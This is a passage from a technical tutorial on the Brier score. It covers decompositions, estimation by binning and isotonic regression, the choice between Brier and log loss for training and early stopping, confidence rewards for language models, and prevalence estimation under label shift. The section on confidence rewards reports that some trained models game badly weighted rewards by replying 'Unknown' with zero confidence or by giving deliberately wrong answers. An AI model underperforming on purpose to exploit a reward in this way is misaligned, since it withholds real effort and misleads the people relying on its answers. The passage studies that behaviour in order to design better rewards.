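*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* gives an example of people's calibration improving more than their resolution. Its 300 participants, all novices, judged the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. Half the cells were blasts, so the uncertainty was 0.25. One group started with a calibration error of about 0.063 and a resolution of about 0.058, which implies a Brier score of roughly 0.255. They classified 70% of the cells correctly, but they were so overconfident that their probabilities scored slightly worse than a constant 50%. They then practised with a neural network that was 94% accurate but gave cautious probabilities. In a later test without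 the network, their calibration error was about 0.02 lower and their resolution about 0.01 higher. The gain in resolution did not clearly differ from that of participants who saw other versions of the network's output, so the added benefit of the cautious network was mostly better calibration.

### A low score need not mean good calibration

The base-rate forecast is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16. The exaggerated classifier is badly calibrated but scores better, at 0.143, because its resolution of 0.04 is larger than its calibration error of 0.023. Someone who needs trustworthy individual probabilities, such as a patient deciding whether to have an operation, can't judge them by the total score alone.

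The average forecast can't be used to detect miscalibration either. The exaggerated outputs average 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.196, close to the true share of 0.2, because the excess in one group nearly cancels the shortfall in the other. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call agreement of the averages "global balance" and stress that it is strictly weaker than calibration.

Another split, published by Yates in 1982, isolates this agreement. In Hebling Vieira's rearrangement, with s for standard deviation, the Brier score is

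(s of forecasts − s of outcomes)² + 2(s of forecasts × s of outcomes − their covariance) + (mean forecast − mean outcome)²

The terms are 0.002, 0.141 and 0.00002 for the exaggerated classifier, and 0.04, 0.08 and 0 for the honest one. No term can be negative, so a perfect score requires forecasts that vary exactly as much as the outcomes do, and forecasts that all stay near the average can't achieve it. None of the terms is the calibration error, and the exaggerated forecasts match the spread of the outcomes better than the honest ones do, so this decomposition is less useful for deciding whether to recalibrate.

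### Base rates and the skill score

A council where 2% of letters are complaints could give every letter a probability of 0.02 and score 0.0196, far below the informative classifier's 0.12. Most of the gap comes from the difference in uncertainty, which depends on the population and not on the classifier. This is why Hoessly's perfect forecasts for smoking scored worse than his distorted ones for osteoporosis.

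The Brier skill score allows for this, because the base-rate score it divides by is the uncertainty:

skill = 1 − Brier score / uncertainty = (resolution − calibration error) / uncertainty

The honest classifier has a skill of 0.04/0.16 = 0.25, the exaggerated one has a skill of 0.11, and any base-rate forecast has a skill of 0. Skill is negative when a forecast's calibration error exceeds its resolution.

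The skill score makes comparisons between populations fairer but not fully valid. In the example, the classifier puts 60% of complaints and 10% of other letters in its upper group. Suppose it does so in every population, and someone recalibrates its two outputs for each one.

| Base rate | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0196 | 0.0186 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
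| 50% | 0.25 | 0.181 | 0.27 |

The classifier separates complaints from other letters equally well in all three rows. Its skill is low at 2% because even the upper group consists mostly of other letters, so the calibrated probabilities, 0.11 and 0.009, vary little relative to the uncertainty. A skill of 0.05 on a rare class and one of 0.25 on a common class may therefore reflect the same ability to separate the classes.

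The skill score also depends on the reference forecast. If the complaint rate is 12% in one half of the year and 28% in the other, someone who always states the rate for the season has a skill of 0.04 relative to the yearly rate, without reading any letters. Siegert gives an example with forecasts of European summer temperatures, scored with a version of the Brier score for continuous quantities. The forecasts' score was about 36% lower than that of the historical distribution of temperatures, but only 23% lower than that of a simple prediction from the previous summer, which picks up the warming trend. He recommends comparing with the forecast people would otherwise use.

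### Estimating the parts from data

The Brier score can be calculated from forecasts and labels alone, but calculating its parts also requires C, which can only be estimated roughly from the data. With two distinct outputs and 1,000 letters, the observed shares are good estimates of C. But most classifiers give almost every item a different probability. In the five-letter example at the start, each letter would form its own group, with an observed share of 0 or 1. The estimated refinement error would then be zero, and the whole score of 0.182 would count as calibration error, however good the classifier.

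The usual remedy is to put similar forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of positives. Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose a bin holds 100 letters forecast at 0.9 and 100 at 0.3, and 60% of each hundred are complaints. The average forecast and the observed share are both 0.6, so the bin looks perfect, although every forecast in it is off by 0.3. Binning also changes the total, because the binned parts add up to the Brier score of the bin averages. For these letters that score is 0.24, while the original forecasts score 0.33. Siegert's three-score calculation avoids this mismatch if it uses the original forecasts for the first score.

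Narrow bins instead inflate the measured calibration error. With few letters in a bin, its observed share differs from C by chance, and the square of that difference counts as calibration error. For a bin of m letters, the expected excess is C(1 − C)/m. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has a refinement error of 0.12 and 100 letters are sorted into 20 bins of five, its measured calibration error will average 0.12/5 = 0.024, slightly more than that of the exaggerated classifier.

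Ferro and Fricker (2012) report in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* that the standard calculation overestimates the calibration error, underestimates the uncertainty, and can err in either direction on the resolution. In the example with 20 bins, the estimated uncertainty is 0.0016 too low and the estimated resolution is 0.022 too high, and the three errors cancel in the total. For a nearly perfect classifier, whose bins contain almost only one class, the estimated resolution is slightly too low instead. Ferro and Fricker prove that no decomposition can be unbiased for all three parts, and propose one with smaller biases. Their correction matters most when the sample is small or there are many bins.

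The choice of bins remains arbitrary. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) drew the usual diagram of observed shares against forecasts for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, and found that it looked drastically different with 9, 10 and 11 bins. They also point out that a fixed number of bins generally gives biased estimates even with unlimited data.

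### Isotonic regression

Dimitriadis and colleagues replace the bins with isotonic regression, which assumes only that the share of positives doesn't fall as the forecast rises. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm fits it by sorting the items by forecast and starting with each item's label as its estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, the algorithm merges the two and gives both their average, repeating until the estimates never fall.

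For the five letters, the forecasts in ascending order are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Only the second and third outcomes are out of order. Averaging them gives recalibrated forecasts of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, which have a Brier score of 0.1. The original forecasts have a score of 0.182 and the base rate has a score of 0.24, so the estimated calibration error is 0.182 − 0.1 = 0.082 and the resolution is 0.24 − 0.1 = 0.14. The original score is therefore 0.082 − 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.182.

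Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that parts calculated this way are never negative and always add up to the total, under any proper score. If the forecasts take few values and the observed shares rise with them, the results agree with Murphy's formula. In their simulations, isotonic regression estimated C more accurately than every binning method they tried, at all sample sizes. They give these figures for the rain forecasts at Niamey, where the uncertainty was 0.244:

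| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| European weather model, 52 runs | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Same model after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Historical rain frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Purely statistical forecast | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

The raw weather model separated wet from dry days better than the historical frequencies did, but it scored worse than the base rate overall, mostly because it was poorly calibrated. The statistical correction removed most of the calibration error but also lost some resolution, though a difference of 0.014 over 86 days may be chance.

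Isotonic regression assumes that the classifier ranks groups in the right order. Wadekar and Soloff (2026), in *Calibration without labels in multiple testing*, restate the classical result that, with unlimited data, the best non-decreasing replacement for the classifier's predictions is perfectly calibrated even if the ranking is wrong. The replacement does this by merging the groups that are out of order, which lowers resolution.

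With limited data, the method also fits noise. In the five-letter example, it gives two letters a probability of 1 based on their own labels. So even a perfectly calibrated classifier will usually show some calibration error, and the recalibrated score will look better than it would on new letters. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado advise fitting the recalibration on one set of labelled items and measuring the parts on another.

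Li and Yang (2026) show in *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* that, in the worst case, the excess Brier score after isotonic recalibration with n labels is of order n^(−2/3). Ignoring constant factors, that is about 0.16 with 16 labels, seven times the calibration error of the exaggerated classifier, so recalibrating could do more harm than good. With 1,000 labels it is 0.01. Pooling labels helps if many prediction problems have a similar pattern of miscalibration. For 300 problems with 16 labels each, learning the common pattern adds only about 0.0035 to the Brier score, and correcting a constant offset in each problem adds at most about 0.06 more.

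### The noise in the score itself

The total score also varies from sample to sample. The squared errors in the running example have a standard deviation of 0.227, so the Brier score of 0.12 has a standard error of 0.007 with 1,000 letters and 0.023 with 100. With 100 letters, the standard error is as large as the difference in score between the honest and the exaggerated classifier.

Comparing two classifiers on the same letters reduces the noise, because a letter that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. With 1,000 letters, the standard error of the difference is 0.0045, about a fifth of the true difference of 0.023. With 100 letters, it is 0.014, and the exaggerated classifier will get the better score in roughly one sample in twenty.

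## Should a classifier be trained on the Brier score or on log loss?

The council can fit its classifier by minimising either score. Both are strictly proper, so with unlimited labelled letters and a model that can represent any probabilities, minimising either one gives the true probabilities. With a limited model and finite data, the choice affects the result. Log loss is the better default because training on it corrects confident mistakes much faster. The Brier score is still useful for deciding when to stop training and for rewarding language models that state their confidence honestly.

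### How a loss trains a model

Logistic regression, the simplest common probabilistic classifier, multiplies each feature of a letter by a weight and adds up the results and a constant. The total is the logit, z. The sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function converts a logit of 0 to a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2.2 to about 0.9 and a logit of −4.6 to about 0.01. A neural network computes its logit through many layers of weights, but for two classes it usually ends with the same function.

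Training starts from arbitrary weights. The procedure takes a batch of labelled letters, calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly (the gradient), and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. One pass through all the training data is an epoch, and neural networks often need dozens or hundreds of epochs.

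A letter affects the weights only through its logit, so the derivative of the loss with respect to z measures how hard that letter pulls on the model. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p). For a complaint, the log loss is −ln p, whose derivative with respect to p is −1/p. Multiplying by the slope gives −(1 − p). The squared difference (p − y)² has the derivative 2(p − y), which the slope also multiplies. For either outcome y, the gradients are

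Log loss: p − y

Brier score: 2(p − y)p(1 − p)

The table shows them for a letter that is a complaint. The minus sign means that training raises the logit.

| Probability given to the complaint | Gradient of log loss | Gradient of Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.10 | −0.018 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.3 | −0.70 | −0.29 |
| 0.1 | −0.90 | −0.16 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.020 |
| 0.001 | −0.999 | −0.002 |

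Under log loss, the gradient with respect to the logit grows as the mistake gets worse. Under the Brier score, it is largest when the classifier gives the correct class a probability of one third, and it shrinks as that probability falls further. A complaint given a probability of 0.01 therefore has about as small a gradient as one given 0.9, which the classifier already has nearly right. This happens because the sigmoid is almost flat at extreme logits, so a small change in the logit barely changes the probability or the squared difference.

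Log loss avoids this because of its threshold weights. Any proper loss with weight w(p) on the threshold p has the gradient (p − y) · w(p) · p(1 − p) with respect to the logit, where p(1 − p) is the slope of the sigmoid. The weight for log loss is 1/(p(1 − p)), which cancels that slope exactly. The Brier score has a constant weight of 2, so the slope remains in its gradient.

### Slow starts and dead ends

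If a classifier trains on a single complaint in very small steps, raising the predicted probability from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about ten times as long with the Brier score as with log loss. Starting from 0.001, it takes about 65 times as long.

The delay matters most with many classes. A model with K classes usually computes one logit per class and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, the multiclass counterpart of the sigmoid. Before training, each class gets a probability of about 1/K. In *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed an idealised case in which every class has its own noiseless pattern. A class that makes up a share π of the data takes time of order (log K)/π to learn with log loss, and K/π with squared loss on the softmax probabilities. With 1,000 classes, squared loss takes about 145 times as long, ignoring constants.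 Later in training, the remaining loss also shrinks more slowly with squared loss, in inverse proportion to the square root of the training time instead of the training time itself.

The Brier score delays learning only slightly when the two classes are equally common, because an untrained model starts near 0.5. The delay is longer when positives are rare. If one letter in 1,000 contains a threat, a model quickly learns to give every letter a probability of about 0.001, where each letter's gradient is 500 times smaller under the Brier score than under log loss. A larger learning rate can compensate, but it may then be too large for letters whose probabilities have moved to the middle of the range.

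Training on the Brier score can also end at weights that do not give the lowest loss. For logistic regression, log loss is convex in the weights, as *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) shows from its second derivative. Small downhill steps on a convex function lead towards its lowest value from any starting point. The Brier score is not convex, because its second derivative with respect to the logit of a complaint, 2p(1 − p)²(3p − 1), is negative whenever p is below one third.

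Training on the Brier score can miss the best weight even when a classifier has only one weight w and the logit is wx. Suppose one letter has x = 1 and is a complaint, and another has x = 10 and is not. The sum of the two squared differences is lowest, at 0.32, when w is about −0.2. But if training starts at w = 1, the second letter already has a probability of 0.99995, so its gradient is close to zero. The gradient from the first letter then keeps increasing w, and the sum approaches 1. With log loss, the second letter's gradient at w = 1 is about 37 times as large as the first's, partly because its feature is ten times as large, and training reaches the weight that minimises log loss, about −0.28.

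### Wrong labels

Suppose a classifier gives a clear complaint a probability of 0.99 of being one, but a clerk has labelled the letter as something else. Under log loss, the gradient with respect to the classifier's logit has size 0.99, about twice that for a borderline letter at 0.5. Under the Brier score, its size is 0.02, about a thirteenth of that for the borderline letter. The Brier score also caps the loss from any letter at 1, so the clerk's mistake has little effect on a model trained on it. A correctly labelled complaint of an unusual kind would have just as little effect if the classifier gave it a probability of 0.01.

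This tolerance doesn't correct wrong labels. If clerks flip 5% of all labels at random, a group of letters in which 2% are truly complaints will have 6.8% labelled as complaints. Both losses are lowest when the model predicts 6.8%, so a flexible model with plenty of data learns the wrong figure with either one. The Brier score helps when the model has to compromise between letters, because it penalizes confident predictions that conflict with the labels less than log loss does.

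*Robust Partial-Label Learning by Leveraging Class Activation Values* (2025) provides some indirect evidence. Its method trains a classifier on items that have several candidate labels, only one of them right, and adjusts the weight of each candidate during training. Squared error did better than cross-entropy, which tended to put all the weight on one candidate. The evidence is indirect because ambiguous candidates are a different problem from wrong labels, and because the method's loss averages over a distribution of possible probabilities.

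### What happened when researchers tried both

The best-known case for squared loss is Hui and Belkin's *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (2020). They compared the two losses on 28 combinations of a network and a task, covering text, speech and images, with five random starts for each. They kept the published settings, which other researchers had tuned for cross-entropy, and changed only the learning rate and, for tasks with 42 or more classes, the scale of the loss. Networks trained with squared loss were at least as accurate in 22 of the 28 combinations.

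Most differences between the two losses were small. On one speech dataset, squared loss cut the word error rate from 10.6% to 9.8%. On a small set of paraphrases, it raised one network's accuracy from 69.4% to 73.2%. The largest drop was on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, where one network's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 74.6%. Results with squared loss varied less between random starts in 21 of the 28 cases.

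These results are only weak evidence about training on the Brier score, although Hui and Belkin use that name for their loss. They removed the softmax function because it seemed to impede training, and applied the squared difference directly to the raw outputs. The gradient for a raw output z is 2(z − y), which doesn't vanish when the output is badly wrong. Tsiolis and colleagues find the same in their idealised case, where squared loss on raw outputs learns a class in a time of order 1/π, without the factor K. But raw outputs can be below 0 or above 1, and Hui and Belkin measured accuracy, not calibration. *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) offers theoretical support for their finding, but its guarantees also concern how often a classifier trained on squared loss picks the wrong class, not its calibration.

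Two more recent experiments come closer to the council's problem, because they score probabilities. *Forecasting NCAA Basketball Outcomes with Deep Learning* (2025) trained two kinds of network to forecast college games, once on the Brier score and once on log loss. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a language model to give the probability that another model's answer to a question was right. They tested it on questions like those it was trained on and on six other sets of questions.

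| Classifier | Brier score after training on log loss | Brier score after training on Brier score | AUC after training on log loss | AUC after training on Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball, LSTM network | 0.162 | 0.159 | 0.832 | 0.827 |
| Basketball, Transformer network | 0.164 | 0.161 | 0.847 | 0.843 |
| Answer checker, familiar questions | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Answer checker, other question sets | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

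For the basketball forecasts, training on the Brier score gave a Brier score about 0.003 lower than training on log loss did, but ranked the games slightly worse. This suggests better calibration but no better separation, so recalibrating the network trained on log loss might have worked as well. For the answer checker, the two losses gave matching Brier scores on the familiar questions, and log loss gave a lower one on the others.

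Hui and Belkin report that Kline and Berardi (2005) also argued for log loss, after comparing how well very small networks estimated probabilities. Recalibration probably removes most of any difference between the two losses. Berta and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wang, Feng and Zhang, which found that changing the training loss can improve calibration before recalibration but not after it. The choice of loss for fitting the recalibration itself also seems to matter little. *h-calibration* (2025) compared the two on 17 measures and reports that neither was consistently better.

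### Stopping at the right epoch

As a network memorizes its training letters, its loss on them keeps falling, while its loss on new letters falls at first and then rises. The usual remedy is early stopping, in which engineers hold back some labelled items as a validation set, measure the loss on them after each epoch, and keep the weights from the epoch where that loss was lowest.

Berta and colleagues show that the epoch with the lowest validation loss is the wrong one to choose, because that loss is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error, which reach their minima at different times. The chosen epoch is a compromise that minimizes neither. Once a typical neural network separates the training items almost perfectly, it can lower its training loss by making its probabilities more extreme, which makes it overconfident on new items. Meanwhile, it may still be getting better at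 telling the classes apart, which lowers the refinement error.

Berta and colleagues propose choosing the epoch by refinement error alone, since recalibration can remove calibration error afterwards. They estimate refinement error as the validation loss that remains after recalibration. The recalibration method has to be fast, because it runs after every epoch, and simple, because a complicated one would fit the noise in the validation set.

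They use temperature scaling, which Guo and co-authors introduced in 2017. With two classes, it multiplies every logit by the same positive number β. With more classes, it multiplies the logarithms of the probabilities by β and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. (The temperature is 1/β.) If β is 0.5, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and one of 0.99 becomes 0.91. A β below 1 corrects overconfidence, and a β above 1 corrects underconfidence. For two classes, the order of the predictions doesn't change, so the refinement error stays the same. The procedure is as follows:

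1. After each epoch, find the β that minimises the log loss on the validation set.
2. Record the validation loss with that β.
3. When training ends, keep the weights from the epoch with the lowest recorded loss.
4. Apply that epoch's β to all the model's predictions.

The log loss is convex in β, so 30 steps of bisection are enough to find the best value. Berta and colleagues fit β and measure the remaining loss on the same validation items. Cross-validation worked no better, perhaps because fitting a single parameter causes little overfitting.

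They trained two image-recognition networks, ResNet-18 and WideResNet, ten times each on three datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains images of house-number digits. Each run lasted 300 epochs, with a tenth of the training images held back for validation. The table gives the average log loss on the test images for three ways of choosing the epoch. They applied temperature scaling to all the final models, so the differences come only from the choice of epoch.

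| Network and data | Lowest validation log loss | Lowest validation Brier score | Lowest validation log loss after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.014 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.118 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.121 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.803 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.110 | 0.109 |

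The new method cut the loss by about 3% on CIFAR-100, clearly more than the variation between runs, but accuracy and the Brier score hardly changed. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it cut the loss by 4% and raised accuracy from 94.6% to 95.1%, though the reduction in loss is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap. There was practically no reduction in loss on SVHN.

The Brier score may be useful even when the model trains on log loss. In the middle column, stopping at the lowest validation Brier score gave most of the gain on CIFAR-10 without any recalibration during training, but none on CIFAR-100. Berta and colleagues attribute the gain to the Brier score being less sensitive to sudden changes in calibration, and recommend it to engineers who don't want to fit β after every epoch.

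They also tested the method on 196 tabular datasets, which are closer to the council's records than photographs are. On each dataset they tuned a boosted-tree model and two neural networks, trying 30 random settings and keeping the one with the best validation score. On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 items, choosing the epoch and settings by the loss after temperature scaling gave a lower test loss in most cases. Choosing by accuracy often gave a poor log loss, even after recalibration. Results on smaller datasets were noisy, and the advantage appeared at about 10,000 items, with 1,600 of them used for validation.

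The order of the stopping points was similar across the models. On average, log loss gave the earliest stopping point and the Brier score a later one, and both losses gave even later ones after temperature scaling. This fits the explanation that overconfidence appears while a model is still learning and that log loss is most sensitive to it.

### Why the two minima differ even in logistic regression

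Berta and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in a simple model, so overfitting in large neural networks isn't the only cause. The model has two equally common classes, whose features follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance and opposite means. The true probability of one class is then the sigmoid of a weighted sum of the features, with weights w*. A fitted logistic regression has weights w instead.

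The "expertise level" measures how well the direction of the weight vector w agrees with that of w*, and the "confidence level" is the length of w, adjusted for the spread of the features. Doubling all the weights doubles the confidence level but leaves the expertise level unchanged. The refinement error depends only on the expertise level, and the calibration error is zero exactly when the two levels are equal.

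Training does not force the expertise level and the confidence level to be equal. Temperature scaling makes them equal by multiplying w by the ratio of expertise to confidence, so in this model a single number removes all the calibration error. If one class is more common, as when 20% of letters are complaints, recalibration must also add a constant to the logit.

To see when the minima differ, Berta and colleagues add regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Weakening the penalty step by step has an effect like training for longer. They calculate both errors in the limit of many features and many items. When there are half as many features as items and the ideal classifier gets 10% of items wrong, choosing the penalty by refinement error and then recalibrating gives a log loss 2% lower than choosing it by total loss. The reduction reaches 25% elsewhere in the range they examined.

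Which minimum comes first depends on the features. If most features are about equally informative, the calibration error reaches its minimum first, as in the image networks. If a few good features are mixed with many poor ones, the refinement error usually reaches its minimum first. An engineer therefore can't simply train for a fixed number of epochs past the lowest validation loss.

The results apply mainly to models that see their training data many times. Large models trained in a single pass are often approximately calibrated, though fine-tuning them on a specific task can make them miscalibrated. With small validation sets, the estimate of the refinement error can overfit, so Berta and colleagues suggest cross-validation or a more cautious recalibration.

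Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, avoid a separate recalibration step by training the recalibration function together with the network, using only cross-entropy. They treat the two as leader and follower in a game, so each adapts to the other during training. The method needs no separate calibration set, which leaves more labelled items for training, but it adds one setting to tune, the learning rate of the recalibration function. They report that it outperforms the best existing recalibration methods.

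### Rewarding language models for honest confidence

A language model can output an answer along with a probability that the answer is correct. Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes those with high rewards more likely. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, guessing never lowers the reward, and nothing makes the model's probabilities match its true success rate. Damani and colleagues therefore subtract the Brier score of the probability from the reward for correctness.

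Let p be the probability that the answer is right and q the stated confidence. The expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when q = p. It then equals p², so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right.

The reward for correctness is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, an honest model earns −p(1 − p), which is negative unless p is 0 or 1. A model unsure of the answer could avoid the penalty by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Combining the reward for correctness with the log score instead leaves the same loophole. At p = 0.2, an honest attempt earns 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0.

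Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two passages. They removed one or both passages from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with too little information. With the ordinary reward, it got 63.0% right and had an expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, measured in ten bins) of 0.37. With the Brier term, it got 62.1% right and the error was 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the Brier term reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.21 and raised accuracy from 53.9% to 56.2%.

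Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the loophole in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. The table shows how often a 3-billion-parameter model answered correctly after training with different rewards on similar questions. The easy questions included both passages, and the hard ones included neither.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
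| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness plus 0.19 times log score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

Doubling the Brier penalty made the expected reward for an honest attempt p(2p − 1), which is negative below p = 0.5. Accuracy fell by more than half on the hard questions but by only about a sixth on the easy ones. Some models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the full log score, giving up earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt below about p = 0.65. In the last row, a small enough weight on log loss preserved accuracy, which qualifies the case against it. In theory, that weight is safe only if the stated confidence can't go below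 about 0.005. The Brier penalty is bounded, so a weight of 1 or less is always safe without such a limit.

The threshold view of the Brier score leads to the same reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers users who want an answer only if the model's confidence exceeds some threshold, and penalizes wrong answers more at higher thresholds. Averaging the reward over equally likely thresholds gives correctness minus the Brier penalty. A different distribution of thresholds gives a reward similar to cross-entropy.

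If the answers are already good enough, a developer can train only the confidence. *ConfTuner* (2025) does this with a Brier score adapted to the words a model uses to state its confidence, and proves that the expected loss is lowest when the model states the available value closest to its true success rate. This loss doesn't reward correctness, so it can't be expected to improve the answers.

The Brier score also suits systems that see only the result of their own choices. Suppose the council's software sends each letter to one of ten departments, choosing at random according to its probabilities, and learns only whether that department was the right one. When the choice is wrong, the software can't compute the log loss because it doesn't know the right department. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward that still works, c − p, where c is 1 if the choice was right and 0 if not,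 and p is the probability of the chosen department. Averaged over the random choices, the update from this reward is exactly half the gradient descent update on the Brier score summed over all ten departments. A corresponding reward for log loss is c/p, which becomes very large when an unlikely choice is right, so training would be much noisier.

### Choices for the council

For an ordinary classifier with mostly correct labels, the council should train on log loss. If it has at least about 1,600 validation letters, it should choose the epoch and settings by the validation loss after temperature scaling. If it has fewer, or if refitting β after each epoch is inconvenient, it can reasonably use the validation Brier score instead. Because complaints are less common than other letters, the final recalibration should adjust the constant as well as β.

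Training on the Brier score is worth trying if clerks have made many labelling mistakes. The council can avoid the slow start by training on log loss first and switching once most probabilities are roughly right. There is some precedent for this. According to Hui and Belkin, Golik and co-authors found in 2013 that squared error did better than cross-entropy on speech and handwriting after good pre-training. The council should check the result on letters that a careful clerk has labelled, and look separately at rare kinds of complaint, because a Brier-trained model can do badly on them without much effect on its score.

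To compare the two losses fairly, the council should recalibrate both classifiers in the same way and score them on the same held-out letters. Without recalibration, the comparison would mostly measure overconfidence, which recalibration can fix. With 1,000 test letters, a difference of 0.003 in the Brier score, as in the basketball forecasts, could easily be due to chance.

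## How is the share of positives estimated when it differs from the training data?

The council trained its classifier on letters of which 20% were complaints. A year later, it applies the classifier to 1,000 new letters that nobody has read and wants to know what share are complaints. If that share has changed, neither counting the flagged letters nor averaging the predictions gives the right answer. Simple corrections recover the right share, provided that complaints still look the way they did in the training data.

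Machine-learning researchers call this task quantification, a term George Forman coined, but the problem is older. According to *An Equivalence Analysis of Binary Quantification Methods* (Castaño, Alonso and colleagues), the standard correction may go back to Gart and Buck, who in 1966 wanted to estimate the true prevalence of a disease from the results of an imperfect screening test. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) gives a modern example, in which a virus evolves resistance to an antibody treatment. Laboratories can sequence many samples but can test only a few for resistance. A classifier trained on the tested samples can predict resistance from the sequences, but the share of resistant viruses is rising and no longer matches the share in the training data.

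### What has to stay the same

From here on, p is the share of positives in the training data, q is the share in the test data, and h is a classifier's prediction for one item. The usual assumption, called prior probability shift or label shift, is that q may differ from p but the features of each class keep the same distribution. If the classifier identifies complaints among letters, for example, any given word is as likely to appear in a new complaint as in a complaint from the training data, and the same holds for the other letters. The assumption is most plausible when the class causes the features. A disease causes symptoms, for example, and an outbreak increases the number of patients without changing the symptoms the disease causes.

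Sometimes researchers create the shift themselves. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, mention medical studies that recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people. The training data then has p = 0.5, while the disease may be rare among the patients the classifier later assesses.

Under prior probability shift, the classifier's true and false positive rates don't change. In the running example, the classifier predicts 0.6 for 60% of complaints and 10% of other letters, and 0.1 for the rest. Suppose 40% of the new letters are complaints.

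| Prediction | Complaints | Other letters | All letters | Share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 240 | 60 | 300 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 160 | 540 | 700 | 0.23 |

The council sees only the predictions and the column for all letters.

### Why counting and averaging are biased

Classify and count, which counts the letters with a prediction above 0.5, gives a share of 0.30. Averaging the predictions gives 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25. Both are far below the true share of 0.40.

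Averaging the predictions fails because calibration depends on the population as well as the classifier. A prediction of 0.6 is six times as common among complaints as among other letters. When there was one complaint for every four other letters, the odds that a letter with this prediction was a complaint were 6 to 4, a probability of 0.6. Now there are two complaints for every three other letters, so the odds are 12 to 3 and the probability is 0.8. The classifier still outputs 0.6 because its predictions are based on the old share.

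*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) proves that averaging a classifier's probabilities gives exactly the right share if the classifier is calibrated on the test data. With 0.80 and 0.23 in place of 0.6 and 0.1, the average is the correct 0.40. But the council can't calculate those two numbers without labels or the share it is trying to estimate.

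For any share q, the expected results are

flagged share = 0.1 + 0.5q

mean prediction = 0.15 + 0.25q

Counting and averaging are both right only at q = 0.2, the training share. If complaints double from 20% to 40%, counting shows half of the increase and averaging a quarter of it, however many letters the council collects. Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, examined proposals to train classifiers whose counts need no correction, and concluded that this can work only if the share of positives is nearly the same in the training data and the new data.

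If the assumption is wrong and each group has instead kept its old share of complaints, which is called covariate shift, the same 300 and 700 letters would contain 180 + 70 = 250 complaints, and averaging would be right. Tasche (2023) points out in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* that data without labels cannot distinguish the two kinds of shift, so the choice has to be based on knowledge of how the letters arise.

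### Two corrections

The first formula comes from the classifier's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR):

flagged share = TPR × q + FPR × (1 − q)

Solving it for q gives the adjusted count:

q = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (0.30 − 0.1) / (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.4

This method works even with a poor classifier, as long as its true and false positive rates differ. However, the estimate can fall below 0 or above 1. If the classifier flagged only 8% of the letters, fewer than its false positive rate would predict with no complaints at all, the estimate would be −0.04. Forman replaced negative estimates with 0 and estimates above 1 with 1. An estimate far outside this range suggests that the rates are wrong or that the features of a class have changed.

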